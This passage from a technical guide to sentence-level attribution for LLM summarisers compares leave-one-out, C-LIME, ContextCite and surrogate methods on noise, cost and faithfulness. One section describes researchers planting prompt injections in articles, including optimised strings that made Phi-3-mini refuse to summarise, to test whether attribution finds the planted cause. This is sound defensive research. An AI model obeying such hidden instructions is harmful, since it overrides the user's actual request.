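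For Flan-UL2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DeepSeek-V3 and Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct, they scored sentences with leave-one-out only. They then ran C-LIME on the mixed units, deleting at most two at once. They used as many copies as the document had phrases, including phrases in sentences they had not split.

They describe this as a ratio of about five copies per unit. In the 32-sentence example, however, the rule gives 160 copies for 64 units, or 2.5 per unit, and a total of 192 calls instead of the 352 needed for five copies per unit. A study that uses these settings should therefore report the number of calls as well as the ratio.

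### Where the variation comes from

Two runs of the same method can give different scores because they used different edits, or because the summariser produced different summaries of the same edited text.

The choice of edits adds no random variation to leave-one-out scores, because the method always deletes each unit in turn, but it usually does add variation to C-LIME scores, which rely on a sample of the possible edits. With 64 units and up to two deletions, there are 2,080 possible edited copies, of which 2,016 lack two units. If an investigator with 320 calls tests all 64 one-unit deletions, 256 calls remain for the pairs, so any given pair, including two units that repeat a fact, has about a one-in-eight chance of being tested.

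To separate the two kinds of variation, the investigator can run the same set of edits several times, then draw new sets and run those. Suppose a sentence's score has a standard deviation of 0.02 when the edits stay the same and 0.05 when they change. The second figure includes both kinds of variation. Variances add when the sources are independent, so the choice of edits contributes a standard deviation of √(0.05² − 0.02²), or about 0.046. Adding more edits would then reduce the variation much more than repeating calls on the same edits.

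### Why greedy decoding may still vary

A language model can either pick each token at random, according to the probabilities it computes, or always take the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used greedy decoding throughout. For DeepSeek-V3 and Granite, they also fixed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, so that the same input would give the same output.

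On a hosted model, neither setting guarantees identical answers, because the probabilities themselves can change slightly. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes several users' requests together may group the calculations differently depending on traffic.

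Such differences are usually harmless. But if "shut" and "closed" are almost equally probable, a rounding error can change which one the model outputs, and every later token depends on that word. Setting a seed does not prevent this, because it fixes the random draws but not the probabilities.

Rounding differences also appear when researchers control the hardware. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) computed leave-one-out scores with and without reusing stored calculations. The two sets should have been identical but differed slightly because rounding errors accumulated.

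A provider may also update a model without changing its name. If the investigator queries the original article on Monday and the edited copies on Tuesday, an update between the two would look like an effect of the edits. Querying the original and edited articles in random order avoids this.

Log Prob avoids most of this variation because it scores a fixed summary, so a near-tie between two words cannot change the text. Only small numerical differences remain, unless the provider changes the model.

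Setting the temperature to zero usually means greedy decoding. If readers normally see summaries written with random sampling, the resulting scores describe a version of the summariser that they don't use. It would be better to keep the normal settings and average over repeated calls.

### LIME's instability

The number of edits needed for stable scores depends heavily on how a method samples them. Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, ran LIME with ten random seeds on 100 images from the standard ImageNet collection. For each pair of seeds, they compared the 20 highest-scoring regions using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one. At the default setting, the index was only about 0.4 even with over 2,000 samples, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 regions.

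They attribute this to LIME's weights. Their formula gives a copy with m missing regions a weight of exp(−m/σ²) under the Euclidean distance they use in their calculations, or exp(−m²/σ²) if distance is the number of deletions. With σ at its default of 0.25, the Euclidean version gives a copy with one missing region a weight of about 10⁻⁷. For an image with 20 regions, a copy with half of them missing has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Random deletion leaves at most one of the 20 regions missing only about once in 50,000 samples, so almost every sample has a negligible weight. LIME's penalty on large coefficients then dominates the fit and pulls the scores towards zero.

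GLIME addresses this by sampling nearby copies more often and giving all samples equal weight. Two versions of GLIME gave stable results with 200 to 400 samples. Stable scores are not necessarily correct, since a method that always returned the same wrong ranking would have a perfect Jaccard index.

The diagnosis does not apply directly to text. The standard text version of LIME uses a different distance, and with its default bandwidth, a copy missing half its units still has a weight of about 0.5. C-LIME also deletes only a few units and has no penalty. Its scores can still vary with the sampled pairs, so an investigator should run it with several seeds before relying on the ranking.

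### Finding the noise floor

The way to measure random variation with the fewest queries is to send the unedited article many times and compare each new summary with the target. The spread of the resulting similarity scores is the noise floor, the amount of change to expect when nothing has been removed.

Suppose 20 calls with the Mill Bridge article give a value of 1.0 fourteen times and 0.9 six times, because the wording sometimes changes. The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation is about 0.046.

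The mean corrects a bias in leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out usually subtracts each edited copy's value from 1, the value of the target compared with itself. But the edited copies receive new summaries, which would average only 0.97 even if the edits had no effect, so a sentence with no influence would score 0.03 on average. Subtracting from 0.97 instead removes this bias.

The standard deviation shows how many repeats the study needs. If the investigator queries each edited copy five times and the spread is the same for every copy, the standard error of a score is:

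√(0.0021 / 5 + 0.0021 / 20) = 0.023

Here 0.0021 is the variance of the values, and the two terms come from the edited and unedited articles. An approximate 95% interval is the score plus or minus two standard errors, or about ±0.046. If s1 has a mean value of 0.8 over its repeats, its score is 0.17, well above the noise. A score of 0.03 could easily be due to chance. Narrowing the interval to ±0.02 would take 42 calls each for the edited and unedited articles.

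The amount of random variation can differ between edits. For example, removing the bridge's name may leave the summariser with several equally good ways to refer to it. The investigator should therefore calculate the spread separately for each edit when there are enough repeats.

### Testing whether an edit changed the output

A permutation test can compare the edited and unedited articles without assuming that the values follow a bell curve. The investigator pools the values from both, shuffles the labels "edited" and "unedited", and recalculates the difference in means. The p-value is the share of many such shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the original one. If the p-value is small, chance is unlikely to explain the original difference.

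The number of repeats limits how small the p-value can be. With five calls for each version of the article, there are 252 ways to assign the labels, so the smallest possible p-value for a drop is about 0.004. That is low enough to pass a 0.05 threshold when testing one sentence, but an investigator who tests 32 sentences should use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms, such as 0.05 / 32 (about 0.0016). No sentence could meet that threshold, even if all five of its values were below all five of the originals.

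Querying the original 20 times solves this, because all the tests can share those calls. With five calls per edited copy, there are 53,130 ways to assign the labels, enough for the stricter threshold. The study then takes 180 calls.

Comparing every summary with one target can also miss a real change. Suppose that, given the original article, the model produces the target half the time and a summary about traffic the other half. Deleting a sentence might replace the traffic summary with one about repairs that is equally similar to the target. The mean value would stay the same even though the model's output had changed.

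To detect this, the investigator can compare the summaries with each other. If the edit has no effect, a summary of the edited article should be as similar to a summary of the original as two summaries of the original are to each other. The same label shuffling tests this. With 25 summaries there are 300 pairs to compare, but the comparisons use the scalariser and require no more calls to the summariser.

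A significant result shows only that the output changed. The investigator should also report the size of the change, since with enough calls even a trivial difference in wording will be statistically significant.

### Intervals and rankings

For C-LIME, a bootstrap can estimate how much the scores would change with different edits. The investigator draws 320 results at random from the original 320, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The investigator then refits the linear model and repeats the process about 1,000 times. The middle 95% of each sentence's scores gives an interval. Drawing separately from copies with one deletion and copies with two keeps the number of each the same as in the original design. If each edit has repeated calls, the investigator should resample the edits first and then the calls for each edit.

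The bootstrap requires no new queries, but it does not work for leave-one-out, because each sentence is missing from only one copy and about 37% of the bootstrap samples would omit that copy. Intervals for leave-one-out should come from repeated calls instead.

A bootstrap also cannot correct for edits missing from the sample. If no copy lacks both s3 and s5, the interval for each may be narrow and close to zero, and it will not show the effect of removing both. The interval measures random variation in the score, and even a precisely estimated score may be the wrong measure of importance.

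Readers often care more about the ranking than the scores. The investigator can count how often each sentence ranks in the top three across the bootstrap samples or, for leave-one-out, across repeated runs. A sentence that ranks there in 98% of them has a secure place in the top three. If two sentences each rank there about half of the time, the investigator should report them as tied.

Random variation can also affect which sentences are chosen for splitting into phrases. A sentence that ranks just below the cut-off after a single noisy call may belong above it. If eight places are available, the investigator could repeat the calls only for the sentences ranked fifth to twelfth. The final scores should come from new calls, because scores selected for being high tend to be inflated by chance.

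### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Liu and colleagues show that when the model's probabilities are available, leave-one-out can take far less computation than you would expect from the number of calls. Their system, AttriBoT, does this by combining several shortcuts.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to reuse calculations. A copy that lacks the twentieth sentence begins with the same nineteen sentences as the original, and a standard language model's calculations for those sentences don't depend on what follows. Storing and reusing them, called key-value caching, saves about half of the computation in theory. In practice, it made leave-one-out about 1.6 times as fast.

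Another shortcut scores paragraphs first, then scores the sentences of the highest-scoring paragraphs within a shortened text containing only those paragraphs. If the 32-sentence article has eight equal paragraphs and two are kept, this takes 16 calls instead of 32. The eight calls that score sentences use a text of 300 tokens, so the total input falls from 38,400 tokens to about 12,000.

On questions from HotpotQA, the effect of deleting a paragraph correlated at 0.97 with the sum of its sentences' separate effects. Repeated facts could weaken this relationship in news stories, and the method may discard both paragraphs that report the bridge's closure. If it keeps only one, the closure sentence in that paragraph is the only mention left and gets a high score that it would not get in the full article. MExGen avoids this second problem because it keeps the rest of the article when it splits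 a sentence.

AttriBoT can also replace the target model with a smaller proxy from the same family. The proxy calculates how each deletion affects the probability of the large model's answer. For Llama 3.1 70B, the sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with those from an 8-billion-parameter proxy and at 0.88 with those from a 1-billion-parameter one. A safer version uses the proxy to choose candidate sentences and the large model to score them. The top ten sentences from the 8-billion-parameter proxy included 85% of those with unusually high scores in the large model.

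Together, these methods made attribution over 300 times as fast as before in some settings, and about 30 times as fast as generating the response. Liu and colleagues tested them on three question-answering datasets. They expect the results to apply to other tasks, since many can be written as questions. However, a summary usually draws on more passages than a short answer does.

An investigator with text-only access cannot calculate the hosted model's probabilities or control its cached computations, but can still score paragraphs first. If there is an open model from the same family, the investigator can also use it to choose which sentences to test on the hosted model. The open model's scores should not be reported as the hosted model's scores, because they measure the effects of deletions on a different model.

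### Training a surrogate instead

ESCI, the surrogate approach in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, scores an article without new queries, but it is trained on 20,000 prompts and responses.

ESCI turns each sentence into a vector and trains a network to give every prompt and response an energy, a number that should be low when the two belong together. The loss for a real pair is:

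loss = −log[h(real) / (h(real) + Σ h(mismatched))], where h = exp(−energy / 0.1)

If the real pair has an energy of 0.1 and the only mismatched pair has 0.3, the loss is about 0.13. The loss falls as the gap between the energies grows.

Most of the training (weight 0.9) contrasts parts of real prompts and responses with parts taken from other examples. The rest contrasts the target model's responses with human answers and with text from another model, so that the network learns the target's style. In 500 tests that each paired a relevant sentence with a distractor on the same topic, the network trained on both chose the relevant sentence 95.4% of the time, compared with 57.2%, not far above chance, when trained on style alone.

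The interpreter selects sentences from the prompt. Its loss is the energy of the selected sentences paired with the target statement, minus the energy of the remaining sentences paired with the same statement, plus the length penalty. During training, ESCI can occasionally send the selected sentences to the target model and learn from its new response. These extra queries were optional for the standard benchmarks.

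The two stages took about 30 hours in total on two Nvidia T4 graphics cards. The tests used HC3, a collection of questions and answers, and WikiBio, adapted so that models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. WikiBio is closer to summarisation than HC3 is, but its facts are isolated, such as a birth date or a team name, and lack the repetition and context of a news story. ESCI accepted at most 20 sentences for HC3 and 24 for WikiBio, so the 32-sentence article would not fit without changes.

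The main comparison was with a text-only version of LIME, which deleted random sets of sentences and used up to 1,000 queries per prompt. It scored each new response against the target statement using BERTScore, then fitted a weighted LASSO regression to the scores.

To compare the methods, the study gave the model only the sentences each method had selected and measured how much of the target statement remained. It then removed those sentences from the full text and measured again. The table shows the first result minus the second, so higher is better.

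| Measure | ESCI, Llama | LIME, Llama | ESCI, Gemma | LIME, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.108 | 0.131 | 0.228 | 0.250 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.023 | 0.301 | 0.023 | 0.298 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.124 | 0.421 | 0.204 | 0.421 |

LIME did better in every comparison. The gap is small for entailment, the paper's main measure, and the paper attributes the larger gaps to word overlap. Random selection did much worse than either method, with −0.244 for Llama and −0.283 for Gemma on entailment.

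The paper also reports that ESCI did better than the target models' explanations of their own output. On entailment, this is true for Llama, whose own explanations scored 0.066, but not for Gemma, whose own explanations scored 0.289.

ESCI's advantage is therefore that it saves queries once it has been used on enough prompts. Training takes 20,000 queries, so by the paper's calculation ESCI breaks even with LIME after 20 prompts, but this assumes 1,000 queries per LIME run, which is a lot. ESCI would break even with the 352-call procedure after 57 articles, and with leave-one-out on 32 sentences after 625. Leave-one-out with log probabilities also did slightly better than ESCI for Llama on entailment, with 0.123. An organisation that already has 20,000 logged summaries could avoid most of the training queries, but each new target model or type of task may need its own training run.

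The paper calls its approach observational but suggests that the selected sentences may provide evidence of causes. One of its examples shows why an investigator should still check this by deletion. A user asked why people say "half a dozen" instead of "six", and added "Explain like I'm five". For one sentence of the answer, ESCI assigned 0.82 of the credit to the added instruction and 0.18 to the question. GPT-4o, when asked to rate the sentences, scored the instruction 0 and the question 0.70. Neither method tested the instruction by removing it, which would have taken one edited prompt and a few repeated calls.

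## Testing whether the scores are faithful to the model

One deletion can settle a disagreement about one sentence, but measuring how faithful an attribution method's scores are to the model takes many deletions. Nobody knows the true influence of every sentence in an article, so most tests check a consequence of accurate scores. If the scores are right, deleting the highest-scoring sentences should change the summary more than deleting others.

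### Perturbation curves

A perturbation curve plots how much the output changes as an investigator removes more of the highest-scoring text. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compute it as follows.

1. Divide each unit's score by its number of tokens and rank the units by the result.
2. Delete the top unit, then the top two, and so on, until at least 20% of the article's tokens are gone.
3. After each deletion, measure how far the output has moved from the target summary, using a scalariser chosen for grading.
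4. Plot this drop against the percentage of tokens removed, and join the points with straight lines.
5. Average the curves of all the articles at the same percentages.

The area under the perturbation curve (AUPC) up to 20% summarises the result in one number. A larger area is better here because the curve shows the drop. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* plots the probability that remains, so a smaller area is better there.

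Dividing scores by length matters when a ranking mixes sentences and phrases. A phrase with half the effect of a sentence but a quarter of its length causes twice as much change per token, so it should rank above the sentence.

The Mill Bridge article has 40 words. Under the rule from the comparison of estimators, deleting s2 lowers the value by 0.5, and deleting both s3 and s5 lowers it by 0.3. If every word is one token, s2 makes up exactly 20% of the article. A ranking that starts with s2 therefore gives a straight line from 0 to 0.5, with an area of ½ × 20 × 0.5 = 5. If a ranking starts with s4 and then s2, deleting the first 12.5% has no effect, and the area over the same 20% is only about 0.7.

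Leave-one-out and Shapley values both rank s2 first, so both score 5. Leave-one-out gives zero to the sentences about the closure, but this does not affect its score because the test stops before it reaches them. A 32-sentence article allows about six deletions, but the curve will still not reveal a repeated fact unless the ranking puts every sentence that mentions it near the top.

### How the estimators compare on summaries

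Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed these curves for three summarisers on XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail (CNN/DM). They used the first 1,000 test articles of each dataset for DistilBART, and the first 500 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the 20-billion-parameter Flan-UL2. They used the same scalariser to produce the scores and to evaluate them. This was Log Prob for DistilBART and SUMM for the other two, because the service they used for those two returned only text.

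| Summariser and dataset | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBART, XSUM | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| DistilBART, CNN/DM | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| Flan-UL2, XSUM | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| Flan-UL2, CNN/DM | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, XSUM | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CNN/DM | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

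Dividing an area by 20 gives the average height of the curve. For DistilBART on XSUM, the average height is 0.68 for C-LIME and 0.47 for PartitionSHAP. Since these are drops in mean log probability, C-LIME's deletions cut the probability of a typical summary token by about half, and PartitionSHAP's by a little over a third.

PartitionSHAP came last in five of the six rows, even though it had at least as many model calls as C-LIME and L-SHAP. But it scored spans of tokens, whereas the other two scored sentences and phrases, so the gap cannot be attributed to the estimator alone. Monteiro Paes and colleagues made a cleaner comparison between C-LIME and Captum's version of LIME, using the same units and number of model calls for both. C-LIME did clearly better, but for summarisation they could run this test only with DistilBART on XSUM.

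The exception is Flan-UL2 on CNN/DM, where PartitionSHAP leads by 33.2 to 32.1. Even there, MExGen's curves are higher for the first 5% of tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest that PartitionSHAP does better later because it removes larger parts of the text while scoring, and so finds changes that only large deletions cause. This fits the tendency of C-LIME and leave-one-out to underrate repeated facts.

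Leave-one-out performs almost as well as the more elaborate estimators. It trails the best MExGen variant by 1.5 for DistilBART on CNN/DM and by at most 0.7 in every other row. For the two larger models, the gaps are small partly because all three variants used leave-one-out to choose which sentences to split and differed only in how they scored the resulting mix of phrases and sentences.

The comparison on DistilBART is fairer because each method also scored the sentences itself. On XSUM, leave-one-out reached 96% of C-LIME's area. For a 32-sentence article, leave-one-out needs 76 edited copies over both rounds, while C-LIME needs up to 760. This is a strong reason to start with leave-one-out.

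The published areas have no standard errors, so a difference such as 13.6 against 13.8 is not good evidence that L-SHAP beats C-LIME. The DistilBART areas also cannot be compared with the others, because Log Prob and SUMM have different scales.

### Predicting the effect of new deletions

A perturbation curve depends only on how the scores rank the sentences. An investigator may also want to know whether the scores predict what happens when other sentences are removed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite both ways.

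Their top-*k* drop is the log probability of a statement given the full article, minus its log probability after they delete the *k* highest-scoring sentences. They used *k* = 1, 3 and 5. This is similar to reading a few points off a perturbation curve, but with deletions counted in sentences instead of tokens.

For the other test, they delete random sets of sentences and record the probability the model gives the original statement after each deletion. They predict each probability by adding up the scores of the remaining sentences, then compute Spearman's correlation between the predictions and the actual probabilities. They call this correlation the linear datamodeling score, and it equals 1 when the predictions rank the deletions in the same order as the actual probabilities.

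The table applies the test to four deletions from the Mill Bridge article.

| Sentences deleted | Actual value | Prediction from leave-one-out | Prediction from Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| s3 and s5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| s2 and s4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| s2, s3 and s5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Shapley values rank the four deletions perfectly, so their correlation is 1. Leave-one-out treats losing the closure the same as losing nothing, and its two ties reduce its correlation to 0.89. The perturbation curve was the same for both methods, so this test reveals a fault that the curve did not.

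Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles. They asked Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, to summarise each article in up to three sentences, scored every summary sentence separately and averaged the results. ContextCite with 32 edited copies matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention, gradients or the similarity between source and summary sentences. Attention-based scores came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. A smaller test with Llama-3-70B and fewer competing methods also favoured ContextCite.

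Using more copies, up to 256, sometimes improved the scores further. ContextCite also did better on the top-*k* test than Kernel SHAP, and its lead was clearest when both used few copies.

On news articles, ContextCite's advantage over leave-one-out has to come from deletions of several sentences. It can't do better when *k* is 1, because leave-one-out measures every single-sentence deletion and by definition picks the most damaging one. ContextCite doesn't save queries on these articles either, because they had 32.4 sentences on average, so leave-one-out needed about as many copies as the smallest ContextCite run.

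The prediction test favours ContextCite in another way. The test deletes each sentence with a probability of one half, which is how ContextCite makes the copies it learns from. Leave-one-out uses only articles with one sentence missing. A test with two or three sentences missing would be closer to what most users have in mind, and ContextCite's lead might be smaller on such a test.

### Planting a known cause

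Researchers can test the scores against a known answer by inserting a sentence that changes the output. Cohen-Wang and colleagues did this with prompt injections, hidden instructions meant to override the user's request.

In one ContextCite experiment, Phi-3-mini was asked to summarise Wikipedia articles containing a string of characters optimised to make it refuse. Only about 2% of 1,000 attempts worked, which left 22 articles. ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score 85% of the time. In 20 handwritten attacks on question answering, it ranked the planted sentence first 90% of the time and always among the top three. For a different optimised attack on Llama-3-8B, it ranked the planted text first in 90 of 91 cases.

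In one of the misses, for an article about Tupper Lake, New York, ContextCite gave the highest score to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire. Phi-3-mini also refused to summarise the article without the planted text, so ContextCite had probably found the real cause and the answer key was wrong. Anyone who plants a cause should first check that removing it returns the output to normal.

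These tests are easier than ordinary attribution, because a successful attack changes the whole response. ContextCite did worse when the change was subtle. One injection told the model to mention 10-ball, a type of pool, in an answer about a player. The answer still drew heavily on the rest of the article, and the injection did not get the top score. Someone studying news summaries could plant a smaller detail, such as an invented reopening date, and check whether the planted sentence scores highest for the claim that repeats it.

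### Models' rankings of their own sources

Asking the summariser which passages it used takes only one call. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested this approach with DeepSeek-V3 and Granite-3.3-8B-Instruct. They gave each model its own summary and the article, divided into numbered units, and asked it to list the most important 30% of the units in order. The units were the same ones MExGen scored. The table compares the areas. The same scalariser was again used both to produce MExGen's scores and to grade them.

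| Model and dataset | Scalariser | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | Log Prob | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| Granite-3.3, XSUM | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/DM | Log Prob | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| Granite-3.3, CNN/DM | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3, XSUM | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3, CNN/DM | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

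C-LIME beat the model's own ranking every time. With log probabilities, its area was about twice as large or more. With BARTScore, the gap was much smaller, and for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DM, the model's ranking tied with leave-one-out.

Part of the gap probably comes from the grading. C-LIME ranked sentences by their effect on the same scalariser that was later used to grade the ranking, while the model was asked for "important" sentences without a definition. A model that lists the sentences containing the main facts may do badly under Log Prob, which also responds to sentences that influenced the exact wording. Grading both rankings with a scalariser that neither had used would be fairer.

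*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* reports a less one-sided result from a different test. On biographies and answers, Gemma's explanations of its own output beat text-only LIME on entailment, while Llama's did worse than LIME. The quality of self-explanation may therefore depend heavily on the model and the task. Self-explanation takes little compute and can help choose which sentences to delete first, but it should not replace deleting them.

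### What people find convincing

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also asked the 88 practitioners in their user study, all from one large technology company, to judge how faithful the explanations were. Participants saw DistilBART's summaries of articles from a set of ten XSUM stories, with colours marking each passage's score. They compared pairs of explanations and chose the one that better explained how the model had written the summary.

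They judged explanations based on BERTScore more faithful than those based on Log Prob by 57% to 35%, and the rest saw no difference. This result was only just significant, as its 95% confidence interval ran from 50% to 65%. They also preferred the BERTScore explanations, by 64% to 31%.

Participants judged only whether the coloured passages looked like reasonable sources for the summary. They could not delete a sentence and see how DistilBART's summary changed, so their answers measure perception rather than faithfulness to the model. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge this, though they also say that the study's results agree with their automated tests.

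The comparison of estimators suggests that people's judgements of faithfulness do not follow the area measured from the curves. For DistilBART on XSUM, L-SHAP had an area of 13.8 and PartitionSHAP only 9.4, yet participants tended to judge PartitionSHAP more faithful, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Their judgements of C-LIME and PartitionSHAP also did not differ significantly, although the curves for these two methods are far apart. The only significant difference favoured C-LIME over L-SHAP, which have almost the same area.

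People may prefer BERTScore explanations because the highlighted passages resemble the summary more closely. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* offers some indirect evidence. The study used a simple word-matching search to rank the facts behind each sentence of a biography. The top fact from text-only LIME, which used BERTScore, was among the search's highest-ranked facts in 94% of cases, compared with 17% for a version of LIME that used log probabilities. This does not show which version was more faithful, but a reader looking for matching words would probably find the text-only one more convincing.

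Eleftheriadis, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2025), in *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization*, recall a case in which a faithful explanation looked absurd. An image classifier recognised horses correctly, but the explanation highlighted a copyright mark in the corner of the pictures. Removing the mark changed the classification, so the explanation was right about the model, although a panel of users would probably have rejected it.

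In their own experiments, they compared two ways of explaining a model that summarises videos by selecting fragments. For each method, they masked the fragment it ranked as most influential and correlated the model's outputs before and after masking. A lower correlation meant a more faithful explanation. They estimated plausibility without human judges, by comparing text descriptions of the explanation and the video summary.

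On TVSum's 50 videos, an attention-based method was more faithful than LIME, with a correlation of 0.565 against 0.807 (lower is more faithful). LIME was more plausible, scoring 0.593 against 0.535. On a subset of the videos, when explanations contained three fragments instead of one, the attention-based method led on both measures. The more plausible method may therefore also be the more faithful one, but an investigator cannot assume that it is.

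A user study could test faithfulness more directly by asking participants to predict the model's behaviour. They would see the scores and two possible deletions, predict which deletion would change the summary more, and then learn what the model did. If an explanation led to better predictions, participants would have learned something true about the model from it.

### Where the tests are circular

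Grading a method with the same scalariser it used for its explanations gives it an advantage, and this affects every MExGen result in the two tables of areas. If BARTScore barely changes when a date changes, the explanation will give the sentence containing that date a low score, and the curve will not reveal the mistake.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues partly answer this by using different scalarisers for explanation and evaluation. For DistilBART on XSUM, they built C-LIME explanations with BERTScore and evaluated them with Log Prob. These explanations still outperformed PartitionSHAP's, which were built with log probabilities. The result was similar for Flan-T5-Large on SQuAD, at least in the early part of the curve. MExGen's lead over PartitionSHAP is therefore not only due to using the same scalariser for both steps.

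Their third mismatched test, for Llama-3 on CNN/DM, is much weaker because it used BARTScore to produce the explanations and SUMM to grade them. The two are nearly interchangeable and share DistilBART's errors.

DistilBART's double role also complicates the comparison of scalarisers on its own summaries. Monteiro Paes and colleagues used SUMM as one of the graders, so DistilBART helped to grade explanations of its own output. This does not affect DistilBART's rows in the first table of areas, which use Log Prob. In the rows for Flan-UL2 and Llama-3, the grader was a different model from the one being explained, but those areas still depend on the probabilities that a small news summariser assigns to summaries.

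Grading the scores with deletion curves adds further circularity, because the curves delete text just as the explanations did. If the Mill Bridge summary changes because deleting s1 leaves "its" with nothing to refer to, leave-one-out will give s1 a high score, and the first deletion on the curve will confirm it. Both results correctly reflect the effect of deleting s1, but neither shows that the information in s1 mattered.

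*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated set of edits and a tolerance for error, and requires that the model's training covered those edits. Perturbation methods fail by this standard. The requirement is hard for an outsider to check, and the objection behind it, that edited inputs are out of distribution, is weak when an article is missing only one sentence. Stating the edits is still good practice, because others can then test a claim such as "faithful for deletions of up to three sentences".

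*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that perturbation tests are unreliable for large language models for two reasons. The first is that the model may already know the deleted fact. In that case, the sentence did not influence this output, and the test is right to penalise an explanation that highlighted it. The second, more troubling reason is that the model may react to patterns in edited or synthetic inputs. For example, it may prefer text written by a language model. Replacing deletions with fluent rewrites therefore removes an artefact of deletion but may introduce this one.

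The tests that compared ESCI, the trained surrogate, with LIME may also favour methods that select more sentences, whether or not their attributions are good. A method that selected the whole prompt would have done extremely well, because the statement would remain when the selected sentences were kept and probably disappear when they were removed. Any such advantage could explain part of LIME's lead over ESCI, whose training penalises long selections.

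*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the same problem in tests where a token's score sets its chance of staying in the text. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the input, so it looks more faithful. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information. Perturbation curves avoid the problem more simply, by comparing methods when the same share of tokens has been removed.

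Some methods are guaranteed to pass certain tests, so passing is no evidence that their scores are faithful. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives the example of checking whether the scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the full input and for a baseline. Shapley values always pass this test by definition. Giving each of the five sentences in the Mill Bridge article a score of 0.16 would also pass, because the scores add up to the required 0.8, even though two of the sentences have no effect.

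### Controls for a new study

Published results may not hold for the summariser an investigator wants to study. MExGen's tests used models released by early 2025, and even the August 2026 comparison in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* used GPT-4o-Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, all from 2024. A newer model may depend less on any one sentence, or may reword its summary more freely after an edit to the article. The investigator should therefore test the scores on a sample of the study's own articles.

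The scores should at least outperform random rankings. Deleting a fifth of an article will often change the summary whichever sentences are removed, so an area of 13 means little until the investigator knows the area for random deletion. The random rankings should use the same units, and the investigator should average the results from several, because a single ranking may happen to put the most important sentence first.

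A lead-sentence ranking, which deletes sentences in the order they appear, is harder to beat than a random one. News stories usually begin with the main facts, so this ranking may do well even though it requires no queries to the model. If leave-one-out barely beats it, the scores mostly reflect where sentences appear in the story. MExGen's published comparison includes neither a random nor a lead-sentence ranking. Another useful baseline ranks sentences by their similarity to the summary, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues did, and would show whether a text search would have been enough.

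The grading scalariser should work differently from the one that produced the scores. If BERTScore produced them, an investigator with text-only access could grade with Log NLI, and one with log-probability access could grade with Log Prob. Investigators should not use BARTScore to grade scores produced with SUMM, or SUMM to grade scores produced with BARTScore. A person should also read a sample of the summaries with the largest and smallest drops, because two automatic measures can miss the same change.

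To test the scores on unseen edits, the investigator should set aside random deletions of two to five sentences before computing any scores, then check how well the scores rank these deletions by their effect on the model's output. A few of the edits set aside should be of another type, such as rewrites that remove a fact and repair the surrounding text. If the scores predict the effects of deletions well but those of rewrites badly, they may partly measure the effect of text broken by the deletions.

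These checks take a manageable amount of compute. In an article with 32 sentences of equal length, removing at least 20% of the text means removing seven sentences, so each ranking needs seven edited copies. Testing the study's own ranking, a lead-sentence ranking and five random ones takes 49 copies, and 20 unseen edits bring the total to 69. That is about twice as many as leave-one-out needs, but the investigator has to run the checks only on a sample of articles. On a hosted model, the investigator should also compare each drop with the noise floor.

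The investigator should then compare the rankings article by article, because some articles produce large drops under every ranking, which can make it hard to see a consistent difference from two separate averages. For each article, the investigator subtracts the random or lead-sentence area from the method's area. The average difference shows how much the scores add, and resampling the articles gives an interval for it. If the interval includes zero, there is no good evidence that the scores are better than the simpler ranking for this summariser.

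## What the scores show about how the model works

In the first Mill Bridge table, deleting s2 lowered the scalariser's value by 0.4. That figure applies only to that edit, scalariser and decoding method.

### What an edit establishes

This reading is narrow but still causal. The investigator deleted only s2, kept the rest of the prompt the same and observed the result. If the drop is well above the noise floor across repeated calls, the deletion caused it. Researchers call this interventional evidence.

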